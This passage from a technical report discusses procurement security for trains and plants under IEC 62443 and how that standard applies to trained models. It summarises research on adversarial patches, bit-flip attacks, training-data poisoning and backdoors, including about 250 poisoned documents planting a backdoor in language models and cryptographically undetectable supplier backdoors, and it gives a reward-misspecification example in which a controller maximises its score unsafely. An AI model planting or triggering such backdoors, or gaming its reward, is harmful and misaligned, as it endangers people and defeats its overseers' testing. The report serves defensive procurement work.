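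An international successor, IEC 63452, was still unpublished in March 2026. The Department for Transport then listed it as due for publication in 2026 but already recommended it and asked suppliers to align their security management plans with it. EU-Rail called it a draft, and EU-Rail's *Regulatory Compliance* (2026), which traces each requirement back to laws and standards, uses a version from January 2025. A buyer who cites IEC 63452 should therefore name the version and a fallback. The British guidance accepts TS 50701 for the cyber security case, the structured argument that the train is acceptably secure. It also advises that standards adopted later should normally apply only to equipment delivered later, unless both sides agree otherwise.

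### What bidders send

The Department for Transport expects a bid to contain the following, among other things.

| Document | Contents at the bid stage |
|---|---|
| Security level | The proposed level, the reasons for it and any early results of the risk assessment |
| Controls catalogue | Each security control, matched to the level and standard it serves |
| Bill of materials | A first inventory of hardware and software with known vulnerabilities, or the process for producing one if the design is still open |
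| Traceability matrix | Links from each safety hazard to the controls and evidence that deal with it |
| Assurance plan | Proposed checkpoints, who will assess the work, and how independent they are |
| Test plan | Methods, tools and the events that trigger a new test |
| Support plan | Who patches each subsystem, what updates will cost, and which parts lack support for the train's full life |
| Deviations | Each requirement the bidder cannot meet, with the risk and a compensating measure |

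The support plan may be the hardest to write honestly, because bidders can't quote prices today for all the hardware replacements it has to cover. The department assumes a service life of at least 40 years unless the buyer says otherwise. UITP considers five years a practical term for a supplier to guarantee its cybersecurity products, and expects operators to replace commercial security hardware every five to ten years. Over 40 years, the operator may replace that hardware four times or more.

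Bidders can't price monitoring or recovery until the buyer specifies which systems to monitor and how quickly service must resume. They also need to know whether to supply spare equipment for security tests. UITP (2023) recommends collecting the security requirements in one document, which it calls the Information Security System, and attaching a draft contract to the tender.

EU-Rail also requires the supplier's development organisation to hold a certificate under ISO 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and another for its development process under Part 4-1. The railway must also secure the right to audit its suppliers. For the tender process as a whole, EU-Rail refers railways to the *Procurement Guideline* (2024) of the ERTMS Users Group, an association of railways that use the common European signalling system. The guideline is meant to make tenders across Europe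 more alike in approach and requirements.

Outside rail, buyers can start from *Secure by Demand*, which CISA and partner agencies from several countries published in January 2025 for owners of OT in any sector. It lists twelve features to look for when choosing a product, including logging in the basic product, secure settings on delivery, and enough control for the owner to maintain the equipment without depending on the vendor. Buyers can quickly turn the list into tender questions, but it doesn't assign a security level, so they still need the risk assessment.

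### From hazard to evidence

The traceability matrix is the part of the bid that connects security with safety. The Department for Transport wants each hazard in the safety records linked to the relevant cyber risks, each risk to its controls, and each control to a security level requirement, a test result and a claim in the cyber security case. One invented entry for the door controller might look like this:

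| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Doors open while the train is moving |
| Cyber risk | Someone plugs a laptop into a maintenance socket and sends an "open" command |
| Control | The door controller accepts commands only from devices it can authenticate |
| Security level requirement | Authentication of devices, which Part 3-3 requires from SL 2 |
| Test evidence | Testers connect an unregistered laptop, and the controller rejects its commands |
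| Claim in the cyber security case | Only the train's own computers can command the doors |

A buyer's engineer can read the matrix in either direction, starting from a hazard to see whether anything deals with it, or from a test report to see why the test exists and what else is affected if it fails. The department wants the matrix submitted with the bid and updated throughout the train's life. Much of the evidence column will be empty in the bid because the train hasn't been built, so at that stage the buyer is mainly judging the plan.

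The matrix contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. To supplement it after the contract award, UITP recommends that the supplier's detailed risk assessment describe, in plain language, three or four of the simplest attacks that could cause serious physical harm. Managers who would skim a risk score can read these descriptions and decide whether to accept the risks.

### What a certificate shows

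Certificates can shorten the buyer's work, but each part of IEC 62443 covers something different. A Part 4-1 certificate is for the supplier's process of developing products, from security requirements and design through to patches and withdrawal from sale. Assessors grade the process on four maturity levels: initial, managed, defined and quantitatively managed. EU-Rail requires at least the third level, and the same level under Part 2-4 for firms that provide integration and maintenance services. These certificates give the buyer little information about the features of any particular door controller.

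A Part 4-2 certificate shows that an assessor found that the product has the functions required for a given level, so it supports a claim about SL-C, the product's capability. CENELEC's draft amendment *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026) would add a binding evaluation method, which should make certificates from different assessors easier to compare.

A Part 3-3 certificate covers an assembled system. According to Security World Market's *Siemens achieves cyber security certification with ATC now included*, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Siemens Mobility's train architecture under Parts 3-3 and 2-4. The certificate now extends to the whole vehicle, including automatic train control. Because the certificate applies to a blueprint, a buyer still needs to check that the delivered trains, including any options, match it.

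None of these certificates establishes SL-A, the level achieved on the operator's own trains, where an integrator may have switched off a certified function to get an old maintenance tool working. They also do not show that the doors stay shut at speed, which is a matter for the safety assessment. Under EU procurement law, a buyer who asks for a certificate from one body must accept equivalent certificates from others.

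### Gates and the penetration test

The buyer needs checks during the project to find out what it is getting. The Department for Transport organises these as cyber security acceptance gates, at milestones such as the design freeze, the first completed train and authorisation to enter service. Bidders propose the gates. Before design work begins, the two sides settle the final set and the documents, tests and repairs needed to pass each gate. The supplier may not go past a gate until the buyer has accepted the evidence or agreed a deviation. At the design freeze, for instance, the operator might check the drawing of zones around the door controller, while moving a connection still takes only an hour.

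Either an independent assessor or the supplier's own staff may assess security. The supplier's assessors must work in a separate part of the organisation from the designers. In both cases, a named person or organisation signs a statement of what they assessed and what they found. The safety assessment continues alongside the security assessment.

The final check before operational approval is a white-box penetration test, in which testers try to break in with full knowledge of the system, including its design, code and passwords. This finds more in a limited time than a test by outsiders, who must first work out how the system is built. It also avoids relying on secrecy, which is unlikely to last 40 years. The testers must be either accredited under CHECK, a scheme run by the NCSC, or approved by the buyer. They test the trackside and maintenance systems as well as the train, in the configuration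 that will carry passengers.

The supplier must fix easily exploitable weaknesses first. For the others, it must show how they fit with the security level the buyer paid for. An SL 2 train is allowed to keep a weakness that only a specialist with industrial skills could exploit, so who pays for the repair depends on the level set in the tender. If the repair goes beyond the original scope, the two sides negotiate a change to the contract. The trains have already been built by then, so the buyer is in a weak position if the tender was unclear. The department tries to reduce that risk by also requiring security tests at the earlier gates, and it regards the penetration test as insufficient evidence by itself.

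UITP would use the results differently. It sees every successful break-in as a failure of the supplier's development process, and considers it a mistake to patch only the individual hole. If testers got an "open" command past the door controller, the operator should ask how the supplier's reviews missed the flaw and whether the same programmers wrote the brake software. The two approaches are compatible, and a buyer would do well to put both in the contract. EU-Rail makes testing a continuing duty of the railway, which must decide what to test, how often and how deeply, and who fixes the problems found. It allows the railway to use a separate test installation, so that nobody has to attack a working signalling system.

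The British guidance never mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning. Its requirements apply to every component that uses software, whether or not it is connected to a network, so they would cover a learned component on a train. Its supplier would submit the same documents and go through the same gates as any other. One of the Department for Transport's general objectives comes close to addressing adversarial inputs. It calls for reducing exposure to "incorrect or corrupted data inputs" that could cause undesirable outputs while the system goes on working. However, nothing in the list of documents for bidders specifically tests for this.

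## What does a security level cover when the component is a trained model?

A trained model can meet every technical requirement for SL 3 and still report that a track is empty when someone is standing on it. The requirements in Part 4-2 of IEC 62443 protect the model file, the computer that runs it, and the connections to both, but they do not cover whether the model's output is correct. A conventional door controller with a programming error can also meet these requirements, but engineers can look for the error in its code. In a trained model, an attacker can plant errors during training or trigger them later with ordinary-looking inputs, and these errors cannot be traced to a line of code.

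Four assets need separate treatment. The weights are the model's parameters, which arrive as a file. The training data usually stays with the supplier. The inference service is the software that passes each picture or measurement to the model and returns the result. The update path is the route a new version takes to the site.

### The seven headings applied to a model

The table applies the component requirements of Part 4-2 to each asset. The standard doesn't mention models, so this is an interpretation, and a buyer would have to get the assessor to agree to it.

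| Heading | Weights | Training data | Inference service | Update path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | Anyone who opens or replaces the file logs in | The supplier controls logins to its own data store | From SL 2, the service proves its identity to the equipment that uses its output | The technician or update server logs in |
| Use control | Only certain roles may change the file | The supplier limits who can add or relabel examples | Only certain roles may change alarm thresholds | At SL 4, two people can be required to approve a change with serious effects |
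| System integrity | The component detects tampering and, from SL 2, checks the file's origin | No requirement covers whether the examples are true | The service checks the form of its inputs and has a predetermined output for failures | From SL 2, the device checks that an update is genuine |
| Data confidentiality | Protection applies if the owner restricts who may read the file | Plant records may contain trade secrets | Pictures and measurements may need encryption | The update contains the weights, so it needs the same protection |
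| Restricted data flow | The file stays in its own zone | Plant records leave through a controlled conduit | Results flow one way to the signalling | Updates arrive through one conduit |
| Timely response to events | The log records changes to the file | The supplier keeps any log | The log records access and errors, but not wrong outputs | The log records each installation |
| Resource availability | A backup exists, and from SL 2 the component checks it before restoring it | No requirement obliges the supplier to keep the data | Essential functions continue during a flood of messages | The operator can return to a known secure version |

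The training data has the weakest protection because Part 4-2 applies to the delivered product. Part 4-1 does require the supplier to secure its development environment, and an assessor could reasonably extend that requirement to the data store. But Part 4-1 describes the development of ordinary software, so a certificate doesn't show that anyone examined the data.

A trained model may need a higher security level for confidentiality than safety equipment usually gets. The German railway guideline leaves confidentiality at level 1, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can test deceptive inputs offline until one works. Part 4-2 lets the owner decide which information needs read protection, so the tender has to list the weights as information that needs it.

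Part 4-2 requires embedded devices, host computers and network devices to check that an update is genuine, but its chapter on software applications has no such requirement. A model sold on its own would presumably count as a software application, so the computer running it would have to do the check, and that computer may come from another supplier. A buyer can avoid this gap by asking for the model and its computer to be certified together. SIST's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), the Slovenian edition of CENELEC's draft amendment to Part 4-2, would delete the separate chapters for each product type and rewrite the general requirement on updates, which may close the gap.

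If the supplier runs the inference service in its own cloud, part of the control system is in a data centre that the buyer can't inspect. The specification PAS 62443-1-6 (IEC, 2025) applies the seven headings to internet-connected industrial devices and cloud services, and covers how the owner and the cloud provider share responsibility.

### Integrity of the model file

The requirement for software and information integrity fits a model best. An intruder might, for example, reach the analysis zone through the supplier's remote access and swap the tunnel-camera model for an altered copy. At SL 1 the component must be able to check its software, configuration and data for changes. It would usually do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any part of the file does. An intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the stored fingerprint too.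 From SL 2 the component must also check where the file came from, typically through a digital signature that only the supplier can produce. At SL 3 it must report an unauthorised change automatically.

Integrity checks matter even for a large model, because a model that tolerates accidental corruption can still be ruined by a tiny deliberate change. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of the 93 million that stored its parameters. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An attacker can also make such a change in the computer's memory after the model file has loaded. Part 4-2 requires the ability to check integrity, but the buyer has to decide how often the check runs.

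A hash or signature shows that the file on site is the one the supplier released. If the model already had a fault when it was released, the hash will still match and the signature will still be valid.

### Input validation

Part 4-2 requires a component to validate any input it uses for process control. In practice, programmers check for values outside the permitted range, invalid characters, incomplete data and messages too long for their allotted memory. These checks are meant to stop an attacker from crashing the program or injecting a command.

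For the plant controller, a range check would reject a pressure of −3 bar or 900 bar, but it would accept a reading of 1.9 bar when the true pressure is 2.4 bar, because 1.9 bar is an ordinary pressure. A more careful check might compare the reading with the previous one or with a second sensor, but the requirement doesn't include this.

Pictures are even harder to check. A 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour picture contains about 6.2 million numbers, each from 0 to 255, and every combination of them is a valid picture. The service can confirm that a file has the right size and format and came from the right camera, but a range check can't recognise a picture that will mislead the model.

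The input validation requirement is the same at all four security levels, so a buyer who pays for SL 4 in system integrity gets stronger protection for the model file and messages than at SL 1, but no more input validation.

### Deterministic output

The "deterministic output" requirement says that if a component can't maintain normal operation, for instance during an attack, its outputs must go to a state chosen in advance. The user can choose to cut the power to the output, hold the last good value, or set a fixed value. Part 4-2 adds an option that depends on the current state of the process. The requirement doesn't demand that a component always give the same answer to the same input, so a neural network whose answers vary doesn't fail it for that reason.

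A learned component can meet this requirement with a few lines of conventional code around the model. If pictures stop arriving or the model takes too long, the tunnel-camera service outputs "not clear". For the plant controller, the process engineers have to choose the state for each output, because holding the last valve position may be harmless in a storage tank but dangerous in a reaction that is heating up.

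Repeatability makes no difference here, because a frozen model on the same hardware and software will normally give the same output for the same picture, apart from tiny rounding differences, even when that output is wrong.

The predetermined state applies when the component can't maintain normal operation, and the supplier defines normal operation. A model that an attacker has fooled still reads its input and answers on time, so by any ordinary definition it is running normally and wouldn't trigger that state. The supplier could define normal operation to include staying within the model's operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The component would then need a way to detect that it had left that range, which is a separate technical problem.

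### Objects in front of the camera

An adversarial input can satisfy all of these requirements. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built one that is directly relevant to the tunnel. They used the weights of a common object detector to compute a pattern that a person could print about 40 cm square and hold in front of the body. When they pasted the pattern onto test photographs, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% for a pattern of random noise. When they filmed a person holding a printed copy, the pattern hid the person from the detector most of the time but tended to fail when it wasn't held centrally.

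During such an attack in the tunnel, the camera would be genuine, the picture would be unaltered in transit, the model file would be intact, and the log would contain nothing unusual.

Results for a bare model can overstate the danger to a complete system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of published attacks on the sign recognition in commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic papers had suggested. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign once they have seen it, so an attack that hides the sign has to work throughout the car's approach. A tunnel model that combines images from several cameras over several seconds should be harder to fool than one that judges a single image, but this can't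 be assumed without testing the whole installation.

Attackers also have different motives in a tunnel. A person who hides from the camera while standing on the track mostly endangers themselves. The more worrying cases are a person who hides an obstacle from the camera and a trespasser whose clothing unintentionally confuses the model.

### False measurements

An attacker who wants to mislead the plant controller has to alter its measurements, either at the sensor or in transit. Part 4-2 helps if the measurements cross a network, because from SL 2 a component must be able to verify that a message is authentic. This check doesn't help if the attacker tampers with the sensor or takes over the device that signs the messages.

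Conventional rule checks can catch crude manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examined how much protection they add on two water-industry testbeds, each guarded by a neural network that looks for signs of attack and a rule checker that tests whether the readings are consistent with each other. The researchers made small changes to the sensor and actuator values, then adjusted the changes until the rule checker accepted them. On average, this cut the neural networks' accuracy by more than half. The networks only monitored the process, but the experiment shows that an attacker can mislead a network with plausible values that pass input validation.

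Some of the clearest evidence of how attacks affect models that choose actions comes from simulated robots. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let an attacker shift each measurement by a small fraction of its usual variation. Under the strongest attack, a hopping robot's controller fell from its normal score of about 3,170 points to below 800. Controllers trained to handle such shifts lost less. The size of the loss doesn't carry over to a chemical plant, because a hopping robot falls over in a moment, while a reaction vessel changes slowly enough for staff to react.

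The attack changes the safety calculation even when a separate relief valve works exactly as designed. With IEC's example valve, the vessel would rupture about once in 1,500 years without the attack, but about once in three years if an attacker could bring the pressure to 2.6 bar every week. The three-year figure is rough, because IEC 61508 uses a different measure for functions needed that often. A safety assessor needs to know how often an attacker could force the valve to act, which no security level specifies.

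### Poisoned training data and planted triggers

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. The damage may be general, or it may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a detector for American road signs trained on data that included stop signs with a small sticker and a false label. The detector performed normally on ordinary signs but classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. After the researchers retrained the model for a different set of signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. A buyer who adapts a purchased model to its own site can therefore inherit a backdoor.

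Learned controllers are open to the same attack. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in models that learned to play video games by trial and error, altering as little as 0.025% of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest. The share of poisoned data may therefore be the wrong measure of how much an attacker must alter. If camera models behave similarly, which the experiment didn't test, a bigger dataset would not by itself protect them.

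Training data can also be poisoned at the buyer's own plant. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) studies models that owners retrain regularly on recent plant data. An attacker who controls a few sensors can feed in false signals during retraining until the model accepts a later attack as normal. Plant security does protect the training data in this case, because the attacker has to reach the sensors first. A strong SL-A for the zones that collect the data therefore matters more to a buyer who supplies training data than to one who buys a finished model.

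### A backdoor that testing can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that a backdoor can be impossible to find by testing, however thorough. In the paper's setting, the buyer leaves the training to a supplier, who returns a model and keeps a secret key. With the key, the supplier can slightly change any input to get the output it wants.

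To state what "undetectable" means, let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\hat{h}$ the model with the backdoor. A test $T$ examines a model and outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "fine". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\left|\Pr[T(h)=1] - \Pr[T(\hat{h})=1]\right| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where $n$ is the length of the secret key and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other such fraction as the key gets longer. The test raises the alarm equally often for both models, so its result is worthless.

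Their general construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Let the honest model output 0 or 1. The supplier adds a small check:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tiny changes to the pixel values can carry the signature. Nobody without the key can produce one, so a tester running pictures through the two models will almost certainly never see them differ. If each random picture had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing a valid signature, a billion test pictures would have a combined chance of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. This assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already relies on.

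This construction hides the backdoor from a buyer who can only run the model, but an expert with the weights might notice the extra circuit. Another result in the paper covers that case, but only for simpler kinds of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. A dishonest supplier draws those numbers from a subtly altered distribution and otherwise trains the model honestly on honest data. Even with all the weights and training data, the buyer can't detect the backdoor unless it can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to general neural networks, but only if the supplier first scrambles the network with a form of cryptographic obfuscation that is still far from practical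 use.

These proofs establish what a malicious supplier could do, but not how common malicious suppliers are, and the result for fully inspected models doesn't cover the deep networks usually used in camera systems. The signature version also requires exact control over the input. Light, dust and camera noise would destroy a signature shown to the tunnel camera, so the attacker would have to insert a digital picture behind the lens. A well-protected conduit prevents that, so the ordinary requirements of IEC 62443 are a real defence against this backdoor. A sticker of the kind used in *BadNets* still works when a camera photographs it, but there is no proof that tests will always miss it.

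This result means that a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier can't rely on testing alone, even if the test report is clean. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss having the supplier prove that it followed the agreed training procedure. The proof would have to cover the random starting numbers as well as the data, because a backdoor can be hidden in those numbers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

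Later work offers a way around detection in some cases. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a buyer can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. The simplest case is a quantity that really is a linear function $f$ of the inputs, with no constant term. For any random shift $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

To evaluate an input $x$ that might contain a trigger, the buyer picks many random shifts $r$, runs the model on $x + r$ and on $r$, subtracts the second output from the first, and combines the results with a method that tolerates a few wrong outputs. The model never receives $x$ itself, and the random shift removes the trigger. This works without access to the weights, provided that the model is accurate on most ordinary inputs.

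The guarantee depends on the true answer having a known, simple mathematical form. The paper proves it for functions close to linear or polynomial, and for another class that a few regular patterns can summarise. Whether a picture contains a person has no such form, so the tunnel-camera model gets no guarantee. Part of the plant controller's task might qualify, since engineers often treat a process as linear near its normal operating point. The shifted measurements would still have to stay within the range where the model is accurate, and the controller would have to run the model many times for each command. So far the method is more useful as evidence that undetectable backdoors can be avoided than as a tender requirement.

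### Extend IEC 62443, or add separate requirements?

In its 2025 position paper, ISA presents IEC 62443 as a comprehensive framework for "current and future" vulnerabilities in control systems. In the same paper, ISA warns that AI is open to "genuinely new forms of attack", including data poisoning, and that it has no well-established assurance regime, but does not explain how the existing requirements would deal with these attacks.

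Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, supplies the missing step. Thermos, of the security firm Palindrome Technologies, would keep IEC 62443 as the foundation and treat data pipelines, model stores and inference services as parts of the control system as soon as they influence operations. To this he adds four kinds of evidence:

- a check that the design drawings show the AI function with its data flows, update mechanism and suppliers;
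- tests of its behaviour under representative process conditions;
- adversarial tests with corrupted data, manipulated inputs and compromised files;
- monitoring after installation for drift, changed software and staff who rely on the model too much.

He would also demand more evidence as a model moves from giving advice to acting by itself. His approach has practical advantages, since buyers and suppliers already know the zones and the seven headings, and most attacks on a model still go through a network. But no IEC 62443 requirement covers the added evidence, so a supplier can meet a tender that cites only the standard without providing it.

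*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), takes the other approach and sets requirements for AI directly. It groups them under 13 principles, from design to disposal, and assigns them mainly to developers, system operators and those who control the data. In the tunnel example, the supplier would be the developer. The metro would be a system operator, and the integrator could be one too.

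Several provisions in ETSI's standard address these gaps. Developers and operators must design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. Developers must publish hashes of the model's components and document the origin of any public training data, because ETSI expects people to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Anyone who intends to use a released model must repeat the evaluations. Developers must tell operators about any threat they can't resolve. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after the controls are in place.

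EN 304 223 has its own weaknesses for use in a plant or railway. It sets a single baseline, with no grades for stronger attackers, so a shop's chatbot and a tunnel camera face the same requirements. It doesn't mention industrial control or a safe state for physical equipment. It requires models to withstand adversarial attacks but gives no test or threshold, so a supplier could claim to comply whether its model resists one published attack or twenty.

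NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a vocabulary for attacks, classifying them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It calls deceptive inputs at run time "evasion", as distinct from poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues intend the terms to inform other standards, but a buyer can already use them as a checklist for the threat scenarios in a risk assessment. The taxonomy contains no requirements for suppliers to meet.

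| Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISA's position paper | Opinion | Published in 2025; not binding |
| Draft amendment to EN IEC 62443-4-2 | Proposed change to a standard | CENELEC's members had until 5 June 2026 to respond; the March 2026 text is only a draft |
| EN 304 223 | European standard | Adopted on 8 December 2025; national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | Taxonomy | Published in March 2025; corrected in April, with a further error noted in June |

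EN 304 223 started as an ETSI technical specification in April 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard's content to the British government's code of practice and to guidelines from the NCSC and CISA. TS 104 216, the companion document on assessing compliance, was still in development in January 2026, so a buyer who wants a certificate should first check whether an agreed assessment method exists. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation.

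The draft amendment could have brought the two approaches together, but none of its headings mentions machine learning. The amendment would replace the text of all three requirements discussed above, on integrity, input validation and deterministic output. SIST also prints a new definition of a security level as "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". Braband's objection to the 2015 draft of Part 3-2 applies here too, because the definition no longer mentions the attacker. When the attack on a learned component is a printed pattern or a doctored dataset, the attacker's skill and resources are the most important things for a buyer to specify, so the change would remove something useful.

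A buyer can cite both standards in one tender, since they overlap little and don't conflict. IEC 62443 would cover the installed equipment and EN 304 223 the supplier's work before delivery. The buyer couldn't use either to ask for "SL 3 against adversarial inputs", because neither defines how much effort an attacker should need to defeat a model at each level. Until a standard does, the buyer has to describe the attacker and the test in its own words.

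## Why is a learned component hard to specify?

A tender requirement is useful if two bidders read it the same way and a tester can check it. The requirement for IEC's pressure valve, two seconds to open at 2.6 bar, is clear, and a tester can check it with just a pressure gauge and a stopwatch. A buyer's first attempt at a requirement for the tunnel-camera model would probably be "detect any person on the track". One bidder might price a model that finds adults standing in good light, another might price one that also finds a child crouching behind a cabinet, and both could claim to comply.

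The tester would also struggle, because it isn't clear whether a mannequin counts as a person or whether the walkway beside the rails counts as track. "Detect" could mean in every picture or only once before the train arrives. "Any" allows no misses, which no finite number of tests can confirm. The sentence also sets no limit on false alarms, so a model that stopped every train by always answering "not clear" would satisfy it.

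### A definition made of examples

Careful drafting closes only some of these gaps, because nobody knows how to write rules that pick out a person from six million pixel values. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that developers turn to machine learning because they can't specify the task. A buyer could write "a human body, at least 30% visible", but two people could disagree about whether 30% of a body is visible.

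Training examples determine how a learned component behaves where its written definition is incomplete. One example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system for cars that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives the system's requirements, data and test results in full. The paper reports that the model learned to tell pedestrians from simple geometric shapes only after the developers added pictures of cylinders to the training data. Those pictures made up 0.23% of the development set.

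A model can also learn unintended rules from its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If most pictures of people in a tunnel come from maintenance shifts, the tunnel-camera model could learn to look for orange vests. A buyer can object to a clause in a written specification, but with a hundred thousand training pictures it can check only a sample, and no single picture shows the unwanted rule.

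### Equal scores, different models

Even good data and a fixed training method don't determine the model. Developers usually choose a model $f$ that makes the average error

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

as small as possible, where $P$ is the source of the training examples and $\ell$ measures the error on one example. They then test the model on fresh examples from $P$. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same test error. Which of them the supplier ships then depends on accidents of training.

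Their simplest example is an epidemic. In its early days, the number of infected people grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only that difference. For illustration, $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ and $\beta = 0.25$ with $D = 20$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the standard formula for the peak gives about 5% of the population infected at once in the first case and 48% in the second. A plant controller trained on records of uneventful operation could have the same problem, since many different controllers fit those records equally well.

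To see how much this matters for images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary pictures and on harder ones. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

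| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but on pixelated ones the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied 24 times as much. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on corrupted ones. The spread was small for pictures with altered brightness. But two ResNet-50 copies typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary pictures and on 51% of those with unusual settings.

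The researchers repeated the experiment with ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between copies on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. That test set had only 287 photographs, but a statistical test suggested that its size alone did not explain the variation. A metro that replaces its tunnel cameras could have the same problem.

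Later work has mostly confirmed and refined the finding. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of research on equally accurate models, found that 35% of the reviewed papers examined conflicting predictions, while about 24% examined differences other than conflicting predictions or explanations. It also argues that variety is not always harmful. In the tunnel, two models with different weaknesses might catch each other's mistakes. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which was still awaiting peer review, adds that two models can give the same answer based on different features. One tunnel model might answer "not clear" because of a body's outline and another because of the vest, and a tester would see no difference until someone entered without one.

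Remedies so far are modest. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) presents a method that keeps several versions of a model, makes them differ from one another, and adjusts them to the pictures that arrive during use. Compared with an earlier method, it raised average accuracy on corrupted pictures by 2.5% for one model and 3.2% for another. But a model that keeps adjusting is no longer the frozen model the buyer accepted. For now a buyer does better to demand stress tests on named conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, and to run them on the exact file it will install. A retrained model needs the tests again, even if its headline score is the same.

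### Rewards that miss the point

A controller trained by trial and error is also hard to specify because the supplier can't train it on the sentence "run the plant safely and efficiently". Instead, an engineer writes a reward to stand in for that requirement. The reward is a formula that scores each outcome, and training searches for behaviour with a high total score.

Suppose the plant controller earns one point per kilogram of product and loses 1,000 points each time the pressure reaches 2.6 bar and the relief valve opens. Running the reaction hotter yields an extra 300 kg a day but opens the valve once a week. The controller gains 2,100 points a week and loses 1,000, so training favours the hotter setting. The vessel would rupture as often as it would if someone attacked its measurements every week, even though the controller has maximised exactly the score the engineer specified.

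*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, training each controller on the flawed reward and scoring it on the true one. For some of them, the true score fell abruptly once the model grew past a certain size, so good results from a small model don't guarantee good results from a larger one. It sorts the flaws into three kinds, to which the plant examples here are additions:

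- Misweighting: the reward contains the right goals in the wrong proportions, as in the valve example.
- Wrong ontology: the reward measures the right concept by the wrong quantity. An engineer who wants less pump wear might penalise starts and stops, and the controller might then never switch the pump off.
- Wrong scope: the reward covers too small an area. The controller might cool its own vessel by taking cooling water that a neighbouring unit needs.

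*Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the behaviour the system derives from it doesn't meet the user's expectations. It attributes such rewards to people's wrong beliefs about the system and their limited ability to foresee what a formula will lead to, and it proposes algorithms that question the user to find out what they meant. A tender shouldn't leave the supplier to answer those questions alone. The buyer can ask to see the reward, but the binding requirement should be about the plant, for example that the pressure stays below 2.4 bar through a list of named disturbances. A tester can check that without knowing how the supplier trained the controller.

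### A number from the hazard

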